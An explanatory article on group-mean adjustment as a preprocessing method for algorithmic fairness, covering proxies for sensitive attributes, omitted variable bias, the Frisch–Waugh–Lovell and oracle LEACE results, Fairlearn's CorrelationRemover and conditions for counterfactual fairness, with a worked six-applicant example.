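# Removing group means from features: a preprocessing method for algorithmic fairness

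## Why leaving out the sensitive attribute is not enough

Group-mean adjustment is a method in algorithmic fairness, the field that studies how automated decisions come to favour some groups of people over others and how to prevent it. Before a predictive model learns from the data, the method takes each person's value for a feature such as income, subtracts the average of that person's group and adds the average of the whole population. Banks, universities and courts use predictive models to estimate who will repay a loan, do well in a course or commit another offence. Deleting the column that records race or sex often changes these estimates surprisingly little, even though it is the obvious way to keep those attributes out of them.

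Suppose a lender never asks about race and approves every applicant whose household income exceeds $75,000. Contreras (2026) reported from Census data in *Household income hits record, but lower earners lose ground* that the median household income in the United States in 2025 was $91,930 for white households, $73,260 for Hispanic households and $59,980 for Black households. If applicants resemble households at large, the lender approves more than half of the white applicants and fewer than half of the Hispanic and Black ones.

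Chen, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Learning and Testing of Counterfactual Fairness through Data Preprocessing*, simulate a bank whose chance of approving an applicant is a logistic (S-shaped) function of β₀ + βₐ·income + βₛ·race. In their simulations, the median income of the richer group is about 1.65 times that of the poorer group. If βₛ is set to zero, so that the bank ignores race, and the other constants are kept, the median applicant has a 69% chance of approval in the richer group and 52% in the poorer group. A model that learns to imitate this bank's past decisions accurately will reproduce this gap, whether or not its data include race.

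Here, race is the *sensitive attribute* (S), the characteristic that decisions should not depend on. Income is a *feature* (A), any other recorded attribute used in the prediction. A feature that carries information about the sensitive attribute is a *proxy* for it, and several features can act as a proxy together. *Fairness through unawareness* means leaving S out of the model and changing nothing else. *Preprocessing* alters the features before training, and the *downstream model* is the predictor trained on the altered features.

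Unawareness does prevent a model from treating people differently when they differ only in the sensitive attribute. *Equal Opportunity and Affirmative Action via Counterfactual Predictions* (Wang, Sridhar and Blei, 2019) simulates an admissions committee that prefers men. A model that imitated the committee and had sex as an input gave a woman with a test score of 85 a 67% chance of admission, and a man with the same score 84%. Without the sex column, the model must give both applicants the same chance because their inputs are identical.

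American credit law has relied heavily on this kind of equality. According to *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids discrimination by race, sex, age and other characteristics in any aspect of a credit transaction. Regulation B, which implements the act, provides that "a creditor shall not take a prohibited basis into account" when evaluating applicants. *Debiasing Alternative Data for Credit Underwriting* (2024) describes this as fairness through unawareness written into regulation. The older literature's account of the regulation is now slightly out of date. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has eliminated or narrowed three of the regulation's protections, and that two organisations sued over the change in October 2026.

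### Proxies

Some proxies are easy to name, such as the Cohort Default Rate, which the student lender Earnest used in its automated underwriting. *Disparate Impact Lives* (Gray, Hall and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an average rate of loan default for particular colleges, so an applicant's result depended partly on how other people from the same college had repaid. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that such variables led to disparate outcomes. Earnest settled for $2.5 million in July 2025 and will stop using the variable, according to the office's announcement, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*.

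Information about race is usually spread across many features, each only loosely related to it, so removing one variable is usually not enough. Gillis and Spiess, in *Big Data and Discrimination*, tested this with simulated borrowers modelled on real mortgage applications from Boston, with about fifty variables for each. By construction, race had no direct effect on default. They trained a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) on two thousand borrowers and compared its predicted default rates for white, Black and Hispanic borrowers in a new sample. When they removed race, much of the difference between the groups remained. When they also removed the ten variables most correlated with race, the difference shrank but did not disappear. Because the defaults are simulated, the size of the gap is not evidence about real mortgages. But the mechanism is general, since with enough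 features, those that remain can jointly reconstruct the one removed.

Real records show the same pattern. *An algorithm for removing sensitive information* (Johndrow and Lum, 2017) uses criminal histories from Broward County, Florida, to predict re-arrest within two years. Even with race left out of the inputs, both a logistic regression and a random forest produced very different distributions of predicted risk for different races.

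When past decisions depended on race directly, leaving it out also distorts the weights on everything else. Suppose that a lender's past decisions followed Y = βₐ·A + βₛ·S + noise, with the noise unrelated to either variable. A linear regression of Y on A alone gives A the coefficient

βₐ + βₛ · Cov(A, S) / Var(A).

If the lender favoured the richer group, the added term is positive, so the model gives income more weight than the lender did. The extra weight comes from the lender's racial preference. Statisticians call this omitted variable bias, and Johndrow and Lum give it as the reason the effects of an omitted attribute stay in the model.

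Deleting race can even create a disparity where none existed. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, imagine a car insurer that knows the colour of each car. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. In a simple linear version, let a driver's taste for red be A = S + U, where S is 1 for that race and 0 for everyone else, and U is aggressiveness, which has the same distribution in both groups. Let accident risk be Y = U. A regression on both A and S gives Y = A − S, which is exactly right, so equally aggressive drivers pay the same. A regression on A alone cannot separate the two reasons for liking red. If the groups are of equal size and U has a variance of 1, the coefficient on A is 0.8, so the predicted risk for that race is 0.8 units higher on average,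 although the true difference is zero. The formula A − S removes the part of the feature that comes from group membership, and group-mean adjustment aims to do this for features in general.

Models that leave out the sensitive attribute do not always err against the disadvantaged group. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, audited 79,251 personal loans from an online platform whose underwriting excluded race and gender. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7% a year, against 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers, which suggests that Black borrowers paid somewhat less than their risk warranted. Loans to women returned 9.1% and loans to men 8.3%, so women seem to have paid too much. The platform withheld its own risk score, so Coots and colleagues trained a race- and gender-blind model on the same features. It underestimated risk for Black borrowers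 and overestimated it for women. Adding race and gender to the model corrected both errors, but Coots and colleagues write that a lender who did so would violate fair lending laws. Group-mean adjustment faces a related difficulty, because subtracting a group's average requires knowing who belongs to the group.

### Two standards of fairness

Whether a model has "removed" race depends on the standard. Two standards matter most for the adjustment. *Demographic parity* requires decisions to have the same distribution in every group. Writing Ŷ for the decision,

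P(Ŷ = y | S = s) = P(Ŷ = y | S = s′)

for every possible decision y and every pair of groups s and s′. For a lender this means equal approval rates.

Johndrow and Lum show why unawareness does not secure it. If a model uses only A, the distribution of its decisions within group s is

P(Ŷ = y | S = s) = Σₐ P(Ŷ = y | A = a) · P(A = a | S = s),

where the sum runs over all values a of the features. The model's response to given features, P(Ŷ = y | A = a), is the same for everybody. The share of people with those features, P(A = a | S = s), differs between groups, and the approval rates generally differ with it. If the features have the same distribution in every group, the right-hand side no longer depends on s, and demographic parity follows for any downstream model whatever. This is the attraction of preprocessing: get the features right once, and the choice of model stops mattering.

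*Counterfactual fairness*, which Kusner and colleagues introduced, concerns a single person. A decision is counterfactually fair if it would have the same distribution had the person belonged to another group, with their features changed accordingly. In symbols,

P(Ŷₛ(U) = y | S = s, A = a) = P(Ŷₛ′(U) = y | S = s, A = a)

for every y and every other group s′. U stands for the background causes that make up the person apart from group membership, and Ŷₛ′(U) is the decision that someone with that background would receive as a member of s′. Both sides condition on the same S and A because both concern the same actual person.

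Chen and colleagues illustrate counterfactual fairness with a female student who scores 85 on a test but would have scored 95 had she grown up as a boy, with the schooling her brothers received. Unawareness gives her the same chance as a boy who scored 85, while counterfactual fairness gives her a better chance than his because her 85 reflects fewer opportunities. The 95 is never observed and has to come from a causal model of how sex affects scores, so the standard is only as credible as that model.

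A decision rule can satisfy demographic parity without being counterfactually fair. Suppose a lender approves the higher-earning half of its white applicants and the lower-earning half of its Black applicants. Approval rates are equal, so demographic parity holds. But the best-paid Black applicant is refused, and if white would presumably have been among the best-paid white applicants and got the loan. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Wang and colleagues note that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity under their causal model. Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argues that the two are nearly equivalent because a trivial modification makes any algorithm with demographic parity counterfactually fair as well. He also proposes that fair algorithms should preserve the order of individuals within each group, which the lender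 above fails to do. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024), a reply, rejects the equivalence.

### Uncorrelated is weaker than independent

The argument for preprocessing requires features that are *independent* of the sensitive attribute, meaning that their whole distribution is the same in every group. Subtracting group means guarantees only the weaker property that each feature is *uncorrelated* with the sensitive attribute, meaning that their covariance is zero and they have no linear association.

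A small case shows how wide the gap can be. Let X take the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, and let S be the absolute value of X. The mean of X is 0, and the mean of the product X·S is (−1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0, so

Cov(X, S) = E[X·S] − E[X]·E[S] = 0 − 0 · ⅔ = 0.

Yet X determines S completely. If X is income relative to the average, everyone in group 0 earns exactly the average, while half of group 1 earns more and half earns less. Both groups have a mean of zero, so removing the group means leaves every value unchanged. The best linear prediction of S from X is ⅔ for everyone. But a model that can square its inputs recovers S without error, since X² = S for all three values of X. A rule that approves applicants when X² exceeds ½ therefore accepts everyone in group 1 and nobody in group 0.

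Groups often differ in a feature's spread or shape as well as its average. Chen and colleagues warn that any difference in a feature's distribution between groups might make decisions based on it unfair. Subtracting the group means makes a single feature independent of group membership only if the groups' distributions differ in location alone.

### Where the adjustment came from

The adjustment grew out of work on counterfactual fairness. To predict first-year grades at law school, Kusner and colleagues first predicted each student's earlier grade-point average and entrance-exam score from race and sex alone. They then trained their predictor on the *residuals*, which are each score minus its predicted value. With one categorical sensitive attribute, that predicted value is the group's mean. Wang and colleagues added the residual to another group's mean to impute a score for the same applicant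 as a member of that group. They fed these scores into a predictor they had already fitted and averaged its predictions over the groups. Chen and colleagues instead averaged the features themselves, before any training, which gave the procedure its present form. They named it *orthogonalization*. Their paper circulated in 2022, and the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* published it in 2024.

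## The group-mean adjustment and what it guarantees

Let E[A] be the mean of a feature over the whole population and E[A | S] its mean within the person's own group. The adjusted feature is

A′ = A − E[A | S] + E[A].

The adjustment shifts every value in a group by the same amount, so it preserves the order of values within the group and the differences between them. Afterwards, every group has the mean E[A]. With several features, the analyst applies the formula to each one separately.

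Chen and colleagues derive the formula by averaging the values that Wang and colleagues would impute. The imputed value for each group s is A − E[A | S] + E[A | S = s]. Weighting each group by its share of the population makes the last term average to E[A], so the result is A′ = A − E[A | S] + E[A].

In practice nobody knows the population means, so the procedure estimates them:

1. On the training data, compute each feature's mean in every group and in the whole sample, and store these means.
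2. Shift every training value with the formula.
3. Train the downstream model on the adjusted features, without S as an input.
4. For each new case, look up the person's group, shift the features with the stored means, and give the result to the model.

Chen and colleagues call the whole procedure Fair Learning through dAta Preprocessing (FLAP). Step 3 can use any model that predicts from the adjusted features alone. The model never receives S, but the institution still needs to know every applicant's group for step 4.

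### Six applicants

Suppose a university uses admissions test scores to predict the rating, out of 30, that its interviewers will give an applicant. Among six past applicants in its records, group 0 averages 60 on the test, group 1 averages 80, and all six together average 70. The adjustment therefore adds 10 points to every score in group 0 and subtracts 10 points from every score in group 1.

| Group S | Score A | Rating Y | Prediction from A | Adjusted score A′ | Prediction from A′ |
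|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 10 | 9 | 60 | 17 |
| 0 | 60 | 12 | 14 | 70 | 19 |
| 0 | 70 | 14 | 19 | 80 | 21 |
| 1 | 70 | 24 | 19 | 60 | 17 |
| 1 | 80 | 26 | 24 | 70 | 19 |
| 1 | 90 | 28 | 29 | 80 | 21 |

The original scores have squared deviations from 70 that sum to 1,000. Of this, 600 comes from the distance between the group means and the overall mean: six people, each in a group whose mean is 10 points away from 70. The other 400 comes from differences between people in the same group. The adjustment removes the 600 and keeps the 400. The general version is the law of total variance,

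Var(A) = Var(E[A | S]) + E[Var(A | S)],

where the adjustment deletes the first term on the right and leaves the second as it was.

A least-squares line through the original data has slope 500/1,000 = 0.5, where 500 is the sum of the products (A − 70)(Y − 19), 1,000 is the sum of the squares (A − 70)², and 19 is the mean rating. On the adjusted scores, the slope is 80/400 = 0.2. This is the slope within each group, where ten more points on the test go with two more points of rating. The original slope combines it with the slope between the groups, which is 14/20 = 0.7 because their mean ratings differ by 14 points and their mean scores by 20. The within-group slope has weight 400/1,000 = 0.4 and the between-group slope has the remaining 0.6, which gives 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.5.

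The fitted line is Ŷ = −16 + 0.5·A before the adjustment and Ŷ = 5 + 0.2·A′ after it. The average prediction goes from 14 in group 0 and 24 in group 1 to 19 in both groups.

The ten-point gap had two sources: the interviewers' bonus to group 1 and the difference in test scores. The ratings follow Y = 0.2·A + 10·S exactly, so interviewers gave members of group 1 ten points more than members of group 0 with the same score. Omitted variable bias turns part of this bonus into extra weight on the score. If the university corrected only the weight, by predicting 5 + 0.2·A from the original scores, the gap would shrink from 10 points to 4. The remaining 4 points come from the 20-point difference in average test scores (0.2 × 20), and shifting the scores removes them too.

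The two applicants who scored 70 both had a predicted rating of 19 before the adjustment. Afterwards, the one in group 0 gets 21 and the one in group 1 gets 17, because 70 is a good score in group 0 and a poor one in group 1.

The new model predicts the interviewers' ratings much less accurately. Its squared errors sum to 294, compared with 60 for the model on the original scores and 310 for predicting 19 every time. Its predictions are 7 points too high for everyone in group 0 and 7 points too low for everyone in group 1. The arithmetic is the same whether the interviewers' bonus was prejudice, in which case the university wanted these errors, or the ratings measure something real about the applicants, in which case they are just errors.

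An adjusted score can also be impossible to obtain on the test. If the maximum is 100, a new applicant from group 0 who scores 95 gets an adjusted score of 105. Chen and colleagues object to a more extreme case among the scores that Wang and colleagues impute. On a test marked from 0 to 1 where men average 0.5 more than women, a woman who scored 0.98 would be assigned a score of 1.48 as a man. A linear model accepts such inputs, but they lie outside the range of real scores.

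### Why the covariance is zero

Within group s, the term E[A | S] is a constant, so

E[A′ | S = s] = E[A | S = s] − E[A | S = s] + E[A] = E[A].

Now let Zₛ be the indicator of group s, which equals 1 for its members and 0 for everyone else. The product A′·Zₛ is A′ for members and 0 for the rest, so its mean is P(S = s) · E[A′ | S = s]. Therefore

Cov(A′, Zₛ) = P(S = s) · (E[A′ | S = s] − E[A′]) = 0,

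because both means in the bracket equal E[A]. Any numerical function of S is a weighted sum of the indicators, so A′ has zero covariance with all such functions as well. For the six applicants, the covariance between score and group is 40 − 70 × ½ = 5 before the adjustment and 35 − 70 × ½ = 0 after it.

Conversely, if a feature has zero covariance with every group indicator, every group mean must equal the overall mean, because every group has a positive probability. With three or more groups, it is important to use the indicators rather than a single column of codes. For example, suppose three groups of equal size are coded 0, 1 and 2 and have means of 60, 90 and 60. The covariance between the feature and the code is 70 − 70 × 1 = 0, although the middle group's mean is 30 points higher than the others, so software that receives only the codes will leave the feature unchanged.

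### The adjustment as a regression

The difference A − E[A | S] is the residual on which Kusner and colleagues trained their predictor. Least-squares regression of A on a categorical S predicts one number for each group, and the number that minimizes the squared errors within a group is the group's mean. The predicted value is therefore E[A | S], and the adjusted feature is the residual plus the constant E[A]. For the six applicants, the regression is A = 60 + 20·S, and the residuals are −10, 0 and 10 in each group. Adding the overall mean, 70, puts them back on the scale of the test. A linear model with an intercept would make the same predictions without the constant.

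This explains why the fitted slope fell to exactly the within-group value. Suppose the university had regressed the ratings on the score and the group together,

Y = a + b·A + c(S) + e,

where c(S) is a separate constant for each group and the error e is uncorrelated with A and with every indicator. Take the covariance of both sides with A′. The term c(S) drops out because A′ is uncorrelated with any function of S. The error drops out because A′ is built from A and the indicators. Since A is A′ plus a function of S, Cov(A, A′) = Var(A′), and so

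Cov(Y, A′) = b · Var(A′).

Dividing by Var(A′) gives the slope from a regression on A′ alone, which equals b. A linear regression on the adjusted feature therefore gives that feature the same weight as it would with S in the model. This removes the omitted variable bias of a regression on A alone, which in the example was 10 × 5/166.7 = 0.3, the difference between 0.5 and 0.2.

Economists know this as the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) traces the name to papers of 1933 and 1963 and states the theorem for blocks of variables, so it covers models with any number of features. *The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell Theorem for Standard Errors* (2020) dates the result to Yule in 1907 and stresses that it is pure linear algebra. The theorem assumes nothing about how the data arose, so it holds exactly for any dataset, whether six invented applicants or a census. In logistic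 regression it no longer holds exactly, and the weight a model learns from adjusted features can differ from the one it learns when S is included.

The outcome needs no adjustment. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) states that taking the residual is crucial for the feature but not for the outcome. Subtracting group means from the ratings turns them into −2, 0 and 2 in each group, but the slope on the adjusted scores is still 80/400 = 0.2. If the university adjusts the ratings but not the scores, the slope is 80/1,000 = 0.08, which matches neither the pooled slope nor the slope within each group.

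Chen and colleagues leave open whether to train with S. One of the learners they try uses S during training and then averages its predictions over the groups, so that S is no longer an input. By the theorem, for a linear regression without interactions, this gives the same predictions on adjusted features as training without S. In the example, both methods give 5 + 0.2·A′.

### The smallest change that works

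Many other edits would make the scores uncorrelated with group membership. For example, the university could give everybody a score of 70, or lower group 1's scores by 20 points and leave group 0's alone. Of all such edits, the group-mean adjustment alters the data least.

The proof comes from research on neural networks. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, works on *concept erasure*, which means editing the numbers inside a network so that it can no longer use a chosen concept, such as gender. The group's method *LEACE* (LEAst-squares Concept Erasure) can edit new cases whose label is unknown. A variant, *oracle LEACE*, requires every case's label, as group-mean adjustment does.

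Let X be the list of features and Z the list of group indicators. The oracle LEACE theorem considers every possible edited version X′ that has zero covariance with Z. The edit may depend on S, on other data or on chance. Among all of these, the mean squared change E‖X′ − X‖² is smallest for

X′ = X + Σ_XZ · Σ_ZZ⁺ · (E[Z] − Z).

Here Σ_XZ contains the covariances between features and indicators, and Σ_ZZ those among the indicators. The symbol ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse, a substitute for the inverse that also works when a matrix has none. The product Σ_XZ · Σ_ZZ⁺ holds the coefficients of a regression of the features on the indicators, so the formula is again the residual plus the overall mean. With two groups it reduces to

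X′ = X + (P(S = 1) − S) · δ,

where δ is the mean of group 1 minus the mean of group 0. For the six applicants δ is 20 and P(S = 1) is ½, so group 0 gains 10 points and group 1 loses 10.

EleutherAI derives the theorem by treating random variables as vectors and projecting one onto the space at right angles to the others. For a single feature, a short calculation is enough. Let B be any rival edit that is uncorrelated with every indicator, and split its change into two parts:

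B − A = (B − A′) + (A′ − A).

Squaring and taking means gives

E[(B − A)²] = E[(B − A′)²] + E[(A′ − A)²] + 2·E[(B − A′)(A′ − A)].

The difference A′ − A equals E[A] − E[A | S], which depends only on S and has mean zero. Both B and A′ are uncorrelated with every function of S, so the last term vanishes. The rival's mean squared change therefore exceeds the adjustment's by E[(B − A′)²], and the two mean squared changes are equal only if B and A′ are the same.

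The example confirms this. The adjustment moves six scores by 10 points each, for a total squared change of 600, which equals the between-group part of the original 1,000. Giving everybody 70 would make the total squared change 1,000, and lowering group 1's three scores by 20 points each would make it 3 × 400 = 1,200.

With several features, the last term vanishes for every pair of them, so the adjustment remains the smallest edit whatever weights the analyst puts on the features or on combinations of them. The analyst doesn't have to decide, for example, how many points on a test should count as much as a thousand dollars of income.

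The adjustment that makes the least total change can still change one group more than the other. If group 0 made up 90% of applicants, with the same group means, the overall mean would be 62, so group 0 would gain 2 points and group 1 would lose 18. The smaller group always moves further because moving fewer people adds less to the total change.

Fairness researchers had already posed a very similar problem. *Removing the influence of a group variable in high-dimensional predictive modelling* (2018) looks for the data matrix closest to the original whose columns are all orthogonal to a group variable. Its examples of group variables are race in predictions of reoffending and the scanner used in brain imaging. Its goal is predictions that are statistically independent of the group, which zero covariance alone does not guarantee. EleutherAI is more cautious about its own result, warning that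 oracle LEACE can even make the concept easier for a nonlinear model to extract, because the edit depends on the label.

### Linear guardedness

Zero covariance is equivalent to a limit on how well an adversary can predict an applicant's group from the features. Suppose the adversary uses a linear predictor, b + w·A′, and measures success with a *loss*, a number that grows as the predictions get worse. The features *linearly guard* the sensitive attribute if, for every convex loss, no linear predictor achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, which is the same for every applicant. A loss is convex if, for any two predictions, the loss at their midpoint is at most the average of their losses. Squared error and cross-entropy, the loss that logistic regression minimises, are both convex.

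*LEACE* (2023) proves that linear guardedness holds if and only if every group has the same mean feature vector. The proof that equal means are sufficient uses Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex loss over a set of predictions is at least the loss at the average prediction. If we replace each person's features with their group's mean, any linear predictor gives each person the average prediction for their group, so the expected loss cannot rise. When the group means are all equal, this gives everyone the same prediction. Every linear predictor therefore does at least as badly as some constant guess.

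For the other direction, suppose that the mean of some group differs from the overall mean. Then some feature A has a nonzero covariance with that group's indicator Z. Let p be the group's share of the population. The best constant guess is p, with an expected squared error of p(1 − p). If the adversary adds a small multiple of the feature and predicts p + w·(A − E[A]), the expected squared error becomes

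p(1 − p) − 2w·Cov(A, Z) + w²·Var(A).

For a small w with the same sign as the covariance, this loss is below p(1 − p), so the features do not guard the attribute. *LEACE* proves this direction with cross-entropy instead, which shows that the means are equal if logistic regression alone cannot predict the attribute better than a constant does.

The best linear prediction of group membership from the six applicants' original scores cuts the squared error from 0.25 to 0.10. With the adjusted scores, the best slope is zero, so the error stays at 0.25.

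The guarantee covers only convex losses. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a linear score can still help rank people by their probable group when the group means are equal. Suppose one group contains four people with 75 points for every one with 50, and everyone in the other group has 70. Both means are 70, so the score linearly guards the group. Yet if the groups are of equal size, a cutoff at 72 sorts nine people in ten correctly. Neither the number of mistakes nor a measure of ranking is a convex loss. A logistic regression fitted to these data would still give everyone the same probability, because the loss it minimises is convex.

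### Equal average predictions

For fairness, what matters more is the behaviour of the downstream model. *LEACE* shows that equal group means are also equivalent to equal average predictions from every linear model, whatever its target. If the model predicts b + w·A′, its average in group s is

b + w·E[A′ | S = s] = b + w·E[A],

which is the same for all s. In the other direction, a model that simply returns one of the features is linear, so equal average predictions from every linear model require equal group means.

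*Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models under Demographic Parity Constraint* (Tierny, Charpentier and Hu, 2025) calls equal average predictions across groups *weak* demographic parity. Only the strong version, ordinary demographic parity, guarantees equal approval rates at every cutoff. A linear regression on adjusted features always satisfies the weak version on the data used to compute the means. A logistic regression satisfies it only for the log-odds, the linear quantity that the S-shaped curve converts into a probability, so the groups' average probabilities can still differ.

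Tierny and colleagues also examine whether the smallest edit to the features works well for prediction, which the oracle LEACE theorem does not cover. They assume that the features are normally distributed within each group and that the outcome is a linear function of the features and S, plus noise. Under these assumptions, they derive the predictor with the smallest squared error among those that satisfy strong demographic parity. It subtracts the group mean from each feature, applies the true weights, rescales the result so that predictions have the same spread in every group, and adds the average prediction for the population.

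If the spread is already the same in every group, the rescaling has no effect, and the formula reduces to the true linear model applied to the adjusted features. Group-mean adjustment then loses no more accuracy than strong parity requires. For the interview ratings, the formula gives 5 + 0.2·A′, the same line as the regression, although six scores don't really form a normal distribution. This result supports the method more strongly than the least-change theorem does, but it depends on much stronger assumptions.

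### The guarantee covers the data that supplied the means

These results hold exactly for the population if the analyst uses the population means. If the analyst uses the training means, they hold exactly for the training data but only approximately for new applicants. Suppose the scores in each group have a standard deviation of 15, and the training data include 50 people per group. The estimated difference between the group means then has a standard error of 15 × √(1/50 + 1/50) = 3 points, so the adjusted group means would typically still differ by about 3 points in the population. With 5,000 people per group, the standard error falls to 0.3 points.

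More features make the problem worse. He and colleagues study the sharing of medical image embeddings, lists of 768 numbers that summarise an X-ray, from which a hospital wants to remove one sensitive fact about the patient. When the features are on a common scale, the squared difference between group means that remains on new data after erasure grows in proportion to the number of features divided by the number of training cases. They also warn against testing the erasure on the same data that supplied the means. A linear classifier trained on that data to recover the attribute will perform at chance by construction. This doesn't show whether the attribute can be recovered from new cases, so the audit needs data that wasn't used in the adjustment.

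Recomputing the means whenever new applicants arrive would make an applicant's adjusted score depend on who else applied that week. If only one member of a group applied, the group's mean would be that person's own score, so the formula would return the overall mean however good that score was.

Pooling training and test data to compute the means is a subtler mistake. Chyzhyk, Varoquaux and colleagues (2022), in *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models*, examined it in brain imaging, where researchers use the same regression to remove nuisance variables such as age or head movement. In one simulation, the scans carried direct information about the outcome, but removing the nuisance variable from training and test data jointly eliminated the ability to predict it. On real scans of about 600 people, used to predict fluid intelligence scores, which decline with age, the joint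 procedure instead made prediction look better than it was. The average error was 4.10 points with no correction for age and 4.08 with the joint correction, which suggested that age hardly mattered. When Chyzhyk and colleagues estimated the correction on the training data and applied it to the test data, the error rose to 5.59, not significantly better than chance. Age is a continuous variable and these were not fairness experiments, but the need to estimate the correction on training data alone applies directly to steps 1 and 4 of the procedure.

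Stored means also go out of date. If group 1's scores rise by 5 points after training and group 0's stay the same, the groups' average adjusted scores will differ by 5 points until someone updates the means.

### Fairlearn's CorrelationRemover

An analyst does not have to program any of this. Fairlearn, an open-source Python library for assessing and improving the fairness of models, includes a tool called CorrelationRemover. The user names the sensitive columns. The tool subtracts from each sensitive column its mean, regresses every other column on the result, and computes

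Z* = Z − (S − s̄)·W,

where Z now stands for the non-sensitive columns, s̄ for the means of the sensitive ones and W for the regression weights. It then drops the sensitive columns from the data. For the six applicants s̄ is ½ and the weight is 20, so a score of 50 in group 0 becomes 50 + ½ × 20 = 60, as before. Fairlearn's *Preprocessing* guide presents the method as the solution to the same least-change problem that oracle LEACE solves, posed for a finite table of data. The weights and means come from the data used for fitting, and the tool reuses them on later data, which must still contain the sensitive columns.

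The guide demonstrates the tool on hospital records of patients with diabetes. The features are the length of the stay, whether the patient had earlier inpatient days, and whether Medicare covered them. The only sensitive column marks whether the patient is African American. Its correlations with the features are small before the adjustment and zero after it, while the features keep their correlations with one another. The example discards the columns for Asian, Hispanic and other patients, so the tool equalises the means of African American patients and everyone else combined. Differences among the remaining groups stay in the data. A user who wants equal means for every group has to supply an indicator for each.

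A setting named alpha controls how much of the association the tool removes. The output is a blend,

alpha × (adjusted features) + (1 − alpha) × (original features),

so 1, the default, is the full adjustment and 0 leaves the data alone. At 0.5 the six scores become 55, 65 and 75 in group 0 and 65, 75 and 85 in group 1. The difference between the group means falls from 20 points to 10, and the between-group sum of squares falls from 600 to 150.

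Halving the difference in the features does not quite halve the difference in the predictions, because the model's weights can change when it is fitted to the adjusted features. The fitted slope is 290/550, or about 0.53, on the half-adjusted scores, compared with 0.5 on the original scores. The slope is higher because the two groups' average ratings still differ by 14 points while their average scores now differ by only 10, so each remaining point of score difference between the groups corresponds to a larger difference in ratings. The average predictions are 5.3 points apart, compared with 10 before. With an alpha of 0.75, the gap is 2.1 points.

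Tierny and colleagues blend predictions instead of features. They mix the best fair predictor with the best unconstrained one, and the gap between the groups' average predictions shrinks in exact proportion to the weight on the fair predictor. This makes it easier for an institution to reach a particular gap, although the unconstrained predictor uses S directly.

Fairlearn's documentation recommends CorrelationRemover mainly for linear models and close relatives such as logistic regression, because a lack of correlation "does not imply anything about statistical dependence".

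## When the adjustment makes decisions counterfactually fair

For arbitrary data, group-mean adjustment guarantees little more than zero covariance between the adjusted features and the sensitive attribute. But if belonging to a group only adds a constant to each feature, the adjusted features are fully independent of the attribute, and any decision based only on them is counterfactually fair. Chen and colleagues proved this within a causal model of how features and decisions arise.

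### The causal model

A *structural causal model* is a set of equations that compute each variable from its causes. Chen and colleagues describe the recorded data with three:

S = f_S(U_S)

A = f_A(S, U)

Y = f_Y(S, A, U_Y)

Here Y is a past yes-or-no decision, such as whether to approve a loan. The sensitive attribute S is categorical and can affect the decision both directly and through the features. U_S, U and U_Y are unrecorded causes that are independent of each other. If A is a test score, U might include talent, effort and luck on the day.

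With the equations fixed, computing a counterfactual takes three steps: infer U from the person's group and features, change the group, and recompute the features. Suppose the test scores of the six applicants follow A = 60 + 20·S + U, where U is −10, 0 or 10 in each group. An applicant from group 0 who scored 70 has U = 10 and would have scored 90 in group 1.

The independence assumption fails if group membership and the feature have a common cause. It can also fail because of who ends up in the data. Ricardo Silva's *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* discusses an example from Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic. In it, some law school applicants have a disability that halves the time they can study. Those who still get good enough grades to apply are probably exceptional.

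Suppose the disability lowers entrance exam scores by 20 points, and disabled applicants would otherwise have scored 20 points higher on average than other applicants. Both groups then have the same mean, so group-mean adjustment leaves the scores unchanged and gives disabled applicants no credit for the lost 20 points. Silva replies that a counterfactually fair predictor can recognise such applicants if the modeller includes the harm of the disability in the causal model. But group-mean adjustment has to infer that harm from the difference between the group means, which is zero here.

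### Residuals, imputed values and adjusted features

The method starts from Kusner and colleagues' lemma that a prediction is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that the sensitive attribute does not affect. Few recorded features meet this condition. In their law school data they thought none did, since race and sex could influence both grades and exam scores. One solution is to postulate a hidden trait, such as a student's knowledge, and infer it from the scores with an explicit probability model. Another is to assume that each score is a function of race and sex plus an error term that is independent of both. The error term is then the residual, which is easy to compute. The second approach makes the strongest assumptions they consider and keeps the most information about each student.

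Wang and colleagues impute a person's score in another group by adding that group's mean to the person's residual. Under this last assumption, the imputed score is the score the person would have had in that group. The adjusted score is the average of these imputed scores. The residual, the imputed score for a given group and the adjusted score differ only by constants, so they carry the same information about a person.

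Averaging the scores and averaging the decisions can still give different results. Take a university that admits everyone who scores at least 65, and an applicant from group 0 who scored 50. The applicant's imputed scores are 50 for group 0 and 70 for group 1. Averaging the decisions, as Wang and colleagues do, gives this applicant a 50% chance of admission. Averaging the scores gives 60, so the applicant is rejected. The two methods agree when the prediction is a linear function of the score.

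Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing*, keep the whole list of imputed values as inputs. For a single decision the list adds no information, because each entry is A′ plus a constant. They study repeated decisions, such as which patients at risk from opioids a counsellor should call each week. A patient's reported pain this week depends on last week's pain and treatment, so group membership affects it both directly and through the past. Subtracting one group mean cannot undo this. Their algorithm therefore works forward in time. In the first week it imputes values from the group means, as before. In later weeks it replaces the group means with predictions based on the patient's group, previous treatment and previous state, and it uses the imputed previous state when it predicts for another group.

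### Why an additive effect is enough

The *additive condition* is that

A = g(S) + h(U)

for some functions g and h. Chen and colleagues call it the "strong non-sensitive" condition and state it with calculus: the derivative of f_A(s, u) with respect to u must not involve s. Integrating over u gives the additive form. In words, moving someone from one group to another would change their feature by the same amount as it would for anybody else.

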